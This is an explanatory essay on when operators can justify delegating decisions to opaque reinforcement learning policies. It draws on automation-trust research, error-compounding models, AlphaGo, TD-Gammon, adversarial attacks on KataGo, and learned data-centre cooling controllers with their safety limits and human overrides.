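# Why people hesitate to hand decisions to reinforcement learning systems they cannot evaluate

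## What a learned policy is, and what it takes to delegate to one

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, and to control robots. The training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A policy may choose well without giving reasons. The person responsible for a process, here called the operator, must decide whether to delegate to the policy, which means letting its choices take effect without approving each one. Operators often refuse or delegate only within narrow limits, sometimes even when the system has the better record. Whether refusing makes sense depends on how anyone could find out that the policy is good, and on how many decisions it will make before a person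 next checks it.

### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the textbook formulation, in which an agent and an environment exchange three signals. The agent is whatever learns and decides. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which can include its own hardware, such as a robot's motors. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, always a single number, and the next state.

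The designers choose the reward, which specifies only the goal. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. This advice is sound, but it leaves the method open, so operators may get a system whose method doesn't resemble anything a person would do.

Their example of a recycling robot shows how simple a policy can be. The robot collects empty cans in an office and distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. With a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. With a low battery it can also go and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A policy here is a table with two rows, for instance "high: search; low: recharge". Formally, a policy gives the probability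 of each action in each state, written π(a|s), so a row may also mix actions. If each row names a single action, there are only six possible tables. An office manager could read all of them in a minute and object to a particular line.

### The same mapping as a table and as a network

Few real processes fit in a two-row table. Sutton and Barto also describe a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria, in which the state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients and the action is a pair of targets for temperature and stirring. Nobody can write out a row for every combination. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), deep RL keeps the guiding equation of the older theory but replaces the exact table with an approximation. This is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets little by little. In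 deep Q-learning, a common version, the network takes in the state and estimates the total future reward for each available action. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. Like the robot's table, this policy maps a situation to an action, but it has no rows to look up. A policy is opaque if the people who use it cannot tell from its parameters why it picks an action.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, exists both as lookup tables and as neural networks, so the two forms can be compared directly. The original tables take the previous advisory and six variables that describe the encounter with the other aircraft, and return the manoeuvre to advise. Engineers produced the tables by optimisation rather than by trial and error, but the tables are still a policy in the sense above. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that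 they take up over 2 GB, too much for older avionics, and describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks that takes up about 3 MB. In the simulations of *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), a network version performed as well as the original table.

Anyone can look up a single entry in a table and correct it without changing the rest, whereas changing one parameter of a network can shift its output in many situations at once. But a 2 GB table is too large for anyone to read in full. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a model "simulatable" if a person could work through it by hand. Much of the difficulty comes from size, so a network with a few hidden units may pass that test where a very deep decision tree may not. An operator with the full ACAS Xu table could look up what the system advises in any encounter and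 still not know why.

### Why a good decision can look like a mistake

RL training maximises the sum of rewards over time, and it usually gives later rewards less weight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If R₁ is the immediate reward, R₂ the next one and so on, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 has two available actions. The first gives a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards, so its return is 2. The second gives a reward of −1 immediately and 10 three steps later, so its return is −1 + 0.9³ × 10 = −1 + 7.29 = 6.29. The second action is better, but an operator who looks only at the present step sees the system choose a reward 3 points lower than it could have had.

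The justification depends on what the policy will do in later steps. RL theory defines the value of an action assuming that the agent keeps following its policy afterward. If a worried operator takes over after the first move, the 10 may never arrive, and the move will look as bad as the operator feared.

This is harder when the 10 arrives only with some probability. The action that loses 1 now is still better if that probability exceeds about 41%, since −1 + 0.41 × 7.29 is about 2. At 45%, the right decision ends in a loss more often than not. The discount factor also matters. If the 10 is certain but γ = 0.5, the same action is worth only 0.25, and the break-even γ is about 0.67. An operator who answers for this month's figures can therefore disagree with a policy trained at γ = 0.9 without a calculation error on either side. A real blunder also loses 1 now, so when the decision is made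 it looks the same as a worthwhile sacrifice.

### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers studied how people deal with autopilots and automatic controllers long before deep RL existed, and their distinctions also apply to RL systems. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. To trust an agent, human or machine, is to believe it will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on it. Low use of a system therefore does not by itself prove distrust, since an operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

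Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for two kinds of bad reliance on automation, "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for neglect or underuse. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

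Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which are frequent when designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and an hourly alarm is wrong 1% of the time whether or not there is one, about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who starts to ignore that alarm is not irrational. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in the job. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

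Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. It leads people to rely on the system more than its performance warrants. The trust gap is the opposite, the amount by which people rely on a system less than they could. Measuring it requires knowing how far people could rely on the system, which is hard to determine when the policy is opaque.

Lee and See say that trust can be based on a system's performance to date, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. An opaque policy reveals little about its process. On their reading of the research, trust is often volatile when it has only one of these bases and can be quite stable when it has several. Trust based only on a good record has just one, which may be part of why people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, a reaction known as algorithm aversion.

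### Decisions, outcomes and whole policies

An operator who wants to evaluate a policy can judge its single decisions, judge its outcomes, or test the policy as a whole.

Experts habitually judge individual decisions by asking whether each proposed action is right. This works well where the expert knows more than the system, requires no waiting, and can prevent disasters. But it counts against a policy the decisions whose benefits come after the period the expert considers, such as the one worth 6.29 above. An expert who approves only familiar moves also learns nothing about the cases in which the system might add something. Researchers have tried to help by attaching explanations to a policy's actions, but somebody has to read even a perfect explanation, and an operator has not delegated any decisions while a person still reviews every one.

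An operator can judge a policy by counting its results and ignoring its moves. This requires no insight into the policy, but the results must be measurable and arrive reasonably soon, and the failures must be tolerable. A single outcome is weak evidence, since a correct gamble can lose. Many outcomes together are strong evidence, but perhaps only about the conditions that produced them. The agent in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had learned the video game Amidar, in which a player collects points by moving along the lines of a board and avoids enemies. It seemed to spectators to have tactics, such as hiding until the enemies had passed. When the researchers removed a single enemy, the agent played significantly worse on average, and the effect grew as they removed more. Apparently it had been using the enemies as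 a signal for how to move and had no robust strategy. Ordinary games could not have revealed this, however many it played, because they always include the full set of enemies.

Testing a whole policy means looking for such cases on purpose. A simulator can produce far more situations than the real process will, including ones too dangerous to create in reality. For some policies, a mathematical proof can cover an entire range of situations at once. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a required property, and either proves that the property holds throughout the range or finds an input that violates it. Its case study was the ACAS Xu networks.

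Such a proof is valuable, but it covers only the property that someone specified. A network can give correct advice in each of several ranges of encounters and still issue a sequence of advisories that fails to keep two aircraft apart. Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks prevent a collision from every starting position. Simulation has a similar weakness, because its results apply to the real process only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

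### How long a process can run between checks

Delegation comes in sizes. A process is small if a person checks the work after every few decisions. It is large if hundreds of linked decisions, spread over weeks and with a lot at stake, run between one human check and the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps. They assume that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that nobody repairs an error once it has occurred. All of n steps then succeed with probability pⁿ, and the length at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to s is

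n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Chance of an unnoticed error per step | Steps for a 50% chance of a clean run | Steps for 90% | Steps for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 69 | about 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 690 | about 105 | about 10 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 1,050 | about 100 |

An operator who wants a 90% chance of an error-free run can thus allow about 10 steps between checks if the system errs on 1% of steps, and about 105 if it errs on 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues stress the encouraging implication that improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible process ten times as long.

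Discouragingly, agents reach high reliability only on much shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to software agents and measured a task's length by the time a human needs for it. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the tasks an agent completes with 90% reliability are about one seventh as long as those it completes half the time. For 99% reliability they are about one seventieth as long, and for 80% roughly a third. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a steeper drop at 80% success, to between a quarter and a sixth of the length at 50%. They had too few tasks to measure the length with confidence at very high rates such as 95%, which are the rates the operator of a plant or a hospital would ask about.

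The ceiling in the table applies whatever the operator's attitude. If a system makes an unnoticed error in 1% of its steps, an operator who trusts it exactly as much as its abilities warrant will still check about every ten steps. Only checking more often than that is part of the trust gap.

The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, shows how much evidence an operator needs to know that the error rate is 1% and not 5%. If n independent runs pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce no failures in n runs only about 5% of the time. So 300 runs without a failure put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. Completing 300 runs takes five hours if each lasts a minute, but almost six years if each lasts a week. Nobody can make a significant change to the system during that time, because the old policy's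 record would not establish the new one's failure rate. Someone must also be able to recognise a failed run, or failures will go uncounted. Large, slow processes yield few runs, so the evidence needed to justify delegating them is the hardest to collect.

An obvious shortcut is to test the steps separately. If 3,000 single steps run without error, the error rate per step is below 0.1%, and by the formula a 100-step process will fail less than 10% of the time. Showing this directly would take 30 clean runs of the full process. The shortcut is valid if errors are independent and a step is no harder inside a long process than alone.

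### Where independence fails

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a very easy task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. If a model had a constant 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of making no errors would fall to half after about 69 steps. For the best model in this experiment, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, that chance fell below half within 15 steps. The decline came partly from the length of the conversation and partly from the errors themselves. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. This second effect was mostly absent in models that reason before they answer, and the best of these in 2025 carried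 out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. How much one error raises the chance of another therefore varies between systems, and it may be much less in newer ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested the shortcut. In four preregistered experiments on two open models, Zhao gave each model a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps, then compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the long version every time. The longer lists that came with the longer task seem to account for the largest part of the effect, so the number of steps may not be the main cause. But long processes usually bring more material with them, so a step that passes when an operator tests it alone may still fail as part of the full process.

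Researchers still dispute how an agent's risk of failure changes overall during a real task. Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that success rates plotted against task length cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy ones.

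Repeated runs are not independent either. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of data from METR, the research organisation behind the measurements of Kwa and colleagues. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. A hundred repetitions of one case are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred different cases, and an operator who applies the rule of three to the repetitions will get a bound that is far too optimistic.

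Dependence between errors can also favour delegation. Suppose that 90% of runs contain no errors, and that in the other 10% each step has a 10% chance of going wrong. The average error rate is again 1% per step, but a run of 100 steps now has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, against 37% if the errors were independent. A bad run, however, contains about ten errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports a roughly similar pattern in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and it rarely recovered from them. The survey treats independent errors as a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed. If failures do follow this pattern, an operator learns little from the average error rate. A check every ten steps would mostly find nothing wrong, but would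 be useful for catching the occasional derailed run early. The survey found no reliable way yet to predict what causes a run to derail.

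## Go: a move experts thought was a mistake, and a weakness nobody saw

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine who has won, but halfway through a game even strong players can only estimate who is ahead, relying on judgment built up over generations. Go therefore makes it possible to compare experts' judgments of a learned policy's individual moves with the outcomes of its games.

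### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind. Its policy network takes in a position and gives each possible next move a probability. DeepMind trained this network on human games to predict what an expert would play, then improved a copy of it by RL, in games against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind also used such games to train a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A tree search combines the two networks by trying out moves, replies, and replies to those replies. There are far too many sequences to try them all, so the search uses the policy network to focus on a few plausible moves and the value network to estimate the result after some moves instead of playing on to the end.

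At each point in the tree, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average estimate of the result after that move, P is the probability from the policy network, N is how often the search has already tried the move, and c is a weight that is the same for every move at that point. Suppose one move has a P of 20%, another has a P of 1 in 10,000, and their Q is equal. The search will not try the unlikely move until it has tried the likely one about 2,000 times, because 0.2 / 2,000 = 0.0001. But if the positions after the unlikely move look good, its Q rises and the search tries it more often. AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often, which can be one that hardly any human would play, even though the search starts from human habits.

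### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Conventional teaching held that such a move concedes too much territory along the side. DeepMind's statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reports that many commentators suspected AlphaGo's surprising moves in this game were errors. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) says that the commentators got over their shock and began to call move 37 "beautiful" and "creative", and that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game, and the supposed errors turned out to have helped it.

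AlphaGo's win proves little about whether the move was good, because many more moves followed before Lee resigned, and a program that strong could have won despite a mistake. The move's rarity doesn't show that it was good either. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that DeepMind also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo lost. In the fifth, an early move by AlphaGo again looked like a mistake. AlphaGo won that game too, but Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether the move had been an error or a good new idea. The final score of 4–1 showed that AlphaGo was the stronger player over the match, so an expert's first suspicion was a poor reason to overrule it.

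DeepMind had delegated every move to AlphaGo, and nobody could overrule it. The fifth game lasted 280 moves, so AlphaGo made 140 linked decisions in it without a human check. If one of the commentators who doubted move 37 had been an operator with a veto, the move might never have been played.

### How backgammon players checked an odd opening

Backgammon experts had faced a similar disagreement more than twenty years earlier, and they had a better way to resolve it. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. Backgammon is a race in which dice limit the moves and a player can hit a lone opposing checker, sending it back to the start. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by "slotting", which meant putting a lone checker on a valuable point despite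 a high risk of a hit. TD-Gammon rated it better to "split" the two checkers furthest back.

In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published a rollout analysis of the two openings. In a rollout, a computer starts from the position after each candidate move, plays the game to the end thousands of times with different dice, and compares the average results. Splitting did better than slotting. A few top players tried it and had some notable successes, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

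Such a check needs thousands of games because the differences are small. In a position from the final match of the 1988 World Cup, three world-class commentators had approved the play of the world's highest-rated player. In TD-Gammon's rollout, a different play scored nearly a tenth of a point better, a difference no player could notice from experience at the table. If every game were won or lost by one point, comparing two moves over 50 games each would give a standard error of 0.2 points, twice the difference in question. With 5,000 games each, the standard error falls to 0.02.

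TD-Gammon played both sides of its own rollouts, so a flaw in its play might distort them. Tesauro accepts that this could happen in theory, but reports that even the rollouts of mediocre programs had proved reliable in most normal positions. The tournament results also gave some independent support.

Experts adopted an opening from TD-Gammon while they could still beat it. Its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, and a later one lost a 40-game session by a single point. They accepted the opening because they could test that one decision by its outcomes, whereas AlphaGo's victories persuaded people to accept move 37.

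### What players learned

Go players soon had programs like AlphaGo to study with. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, to find the best alternative and estimate the player's chance of winning after either move. They scored the quality of each decision as 100% minus the difference between the two chances. A player who chose a move with a 57% chance of winning when the best alternative had a 60% chance would score 97%.

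The quality of professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from sequences others had played before. Until then, moves that departed from known sequences had been about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after controlling for player and stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points. Memorising the programs' moves cannot fully explain the improvement, because roughly 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's and these improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

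Because the analysis used KataGo to rate play, some of the improvement may only mean that players had come to choose moves more like KataGo's. The analysis also stops at move 60. But *Computers and chess masters* gives separate evidence that the programs caused the change. It describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

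These players could see what a program preferred but had to work out the reasons themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the ideas behind the moves. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal activations. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one that it rejected, and looked for a v with as few active components as possible such that

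v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and the worse line. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, a test that removed 97.6% of the candidates, and if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, though one improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, results got better on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there was no comparison group and, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge,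 the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. To anyone who did not foresee the sacrifice, the first bishop move would have looked like a detour. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

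### How a bad player beat KataGo

Both the scoring of Go moves and the chess puzzles treat the program as the better judge. Tesauro had already warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program that learns only from playing itself may see just a narrow range of positions, and might develop "some horrible strategy" that works well enough when the program plays itself. By then, researchers had found faults of this kind in programs for checkers and Go.

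In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a fault in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

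The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that searched with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass down the search tree. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched with ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Amateurs beat the adversary, though, because it otherwise plays badly.

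For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to win. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), people can easily explain how to defend against the method, even to novices.

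Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. No one in those games was aiming for a ring, so even a million more such wins would have been weak evidence of how KataGo would play against someone who was.

### Repairs that held until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a KataGo that searched with only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits by forming a slightly different ring.

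Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual kind might judge large groups of stones too locally.

| Program under attack | Repair | New attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
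|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions in training | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more training of this kind | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from two newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Modified KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program | vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

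Each repair stopped the attacks it was built for and made new ones harder to find. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness completely. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so their results may not apply to later versions.

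How much this matters depends on what people use the program for. Someone who studies openings with KataGo has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, and still chooses each move in their own games. Players have kept using such programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers games up to 2024, calls them ubiquitous in serious study. But someone who bet money on KataGo winning every game against any opponent would be relying on an ability that Wang and colleagues showed it lacks.

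### Why a game is an easy case

Experts relying on intuition would have rejected move 37, and anyone relying on KataGo's long winning record would have judged it sound. Both errors came to light through the results of many games, some of which people had set up to make the program fail. Such results are easy to collect because the rules determine who won, a defeat harms nobody, and researchers can run a copy of the program a thousand times or restart it from any position. Even so, training the adversary that built rings took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's own training had required.

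Tesauro expected the advantage to shrink outside games. A backgammon program can generate as many practice games as it needs, but a program that learns to trade may have only a fixed amount of market history. People checking the trading program face the same shortage, because they can't replay last year's market several thousand times with different chance events.

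## Control rooms: data-centre cooling, a chemical plant and the electricity grid

The people who cool a large building cannot replay yesterday's weather with different settings, so they have the same shortage of data as Tesauro's trading program. But a meter shows them their energy use every few minutes, and many of their errors only waste electricity until someone corrects a setting. In a chemical plant, a bad setting can spoil the product or endanger the staff, and on an electricity grid it can contribute to a blackout. Engineers have tried out learned controllers for all of these processes, and operators sometimes held back for reasons other than distrust.

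### Advice that took too much work

A data centre's servers give off heat, which pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) carry away. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors predicted the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings likely to break an operating limit. On a typical day of live testing, the ratio fell when Google turned the recommendations on and rose again when it turned them off. Evans and Gao report that the system cut cooling energy by up to 40% and overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%. A 15% cut in overhead would lower a ratio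 of 1.20 to 1.17.

Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the operators had learned from this advice, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao adds that engineers had not thought of this, or of reducing a flow of water that they would conventionally have increased. Go commentators took that kind of surprise for a mistake, whereas Google's operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

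These operators disliked the human check and wanted to delegate more. The later system made a recommendation every five minutes, so a person checking them all would have to approve 288 sets of settings a day. This account comes from the system's developers, who had little reason to publish less flattering complaints. But it fits Lee and See's observation that people may leave a system off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

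### How the cooling system acts without approval

By August 2018 the system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it sends a snapshot of the sensor readings to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The system rejects any combination that would break a safety limit or whose effects are too uncertain, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. The data centre's local control system checks this choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

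Each cycle starts from fresh readings, so the system can correct a poor setting five minutes later. The formula for the length of a clean run, which assumes that nobody repairs an error, is too pessimistic for a controller like this. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it lets operators evaluate or limit |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Limit the system to actions whose effects it predicts with confidence |
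| Two checks on every action | Keep actions within limits that the operators define, and again within those of the local control system |
| Continuous monitoring | See whether the plant is staying within its safety limits |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | Limit how long a violation lasts, without waiting for a person to notice it |
| Smooth transfer of control | Limit sudden changes to the equipment during a switch |
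| Constant communication between cloud and plant | See whether the two are still connected |
| Hand-written rules as a backup | Fall back on a familiar way of running the plant |
| Human override | End the system's control at any time, for any reason |

With these mechanisms, the operators decide in advance what the system must never do, then watch the temperatures and the energy bill. They do not have to judge whether a particular setting is a good one. Google also kept the permitted range narrower than it had to, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it later.

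The savings grew from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later, as the system gathered more data. Google measured the savings against the plants' past efficiency, so other changes during those months may account for part of the gain. The drop from 40% to 30% doesn't measure how much the narrower range reduced the savings, because the 40% was a maximum and the 30% is an average.

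Google did not call the system RL in either announcement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case of RL, because it may be predictive control, in which a controller forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. But in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters little to an operator, because either way the settings come from neural networks without reasons.

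### A trial on alternate days

Luo and colleagues tested their algorithm, BCOOLER, with the building-management company Trane. One site was a university campus, the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes BCOOLER proposes values for 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward is the plant's energy use with a minus sign. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random start, predict the results of up to 100,000 candidate actions. If their average prediction for a sensor is μ and the standard deviation is σ, an action passes only if

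μ + σ ≤ u,

where u is the upper limit for that sensor. With a limit of 45°F, an action with a predicted temperature of 44°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F, but fails if it is 1.5°F. Among the actions that pass, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it instead tries a promising action whose effects are less certain, in order to collect data.

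For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the building's usual hand-written rules. They left out the two hours after each change of control and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This gives better evidence than comparing a plant with its own past performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that BCOOLER used 13% less energy in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus. BCOOLER kept to the comfort limits about as well as the rules did. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so an average building might save more. But BCOOLER's advantage shrank in hot weather and at high loads, and neither trial covered a full year.

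Some of the savings came from settings that look wrong on their own. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder than the rules would have, because colder water from the towers saves even more power in the chillers. It also learned to set a chiller to 47°F when the limit for the water supply was 45°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the supply pipe, so the water measured 45°F in the pipe, where the limit applied. An operator with a veto over single settings might well have refused the 47°F setting. That refusal would have been right if the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, since BCOOLER relied on that sensor to stay within the limit.

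Luo and colleagues found that accurate predictions did not guarantee good control. Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings. The old rules had rarely varied the settings, so the records contained little about the effects of changing them. The researchers therefore wrote tests based on expert knowledge. Running too many chillers at a low load wastes power, for example, so they changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. The average result across a few dozen such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version. These tests can show that a network has missed something experts know, but they cannot confirm that it has discovered anything new.

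Setting limits in advance was also hard. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every such situation. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and sometimes they prohibited actions that the old rules called for. The researchers and Trane then had to find the cause and relax some of the limits.

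BCOOLER's networks did not make the decisions with the longest effects. They looked only 15 minutes ahead, and a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run. The researchers also kept the order in which chillers take turns out of BCOOLER's control, because that order can change only every few weeks, a timescale too different from that of the other settings.

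The building used BCOOLER's settings only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could turn it off if it was uncomfortable with BCOOLER's recommendations, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

### Why other data centres are slower

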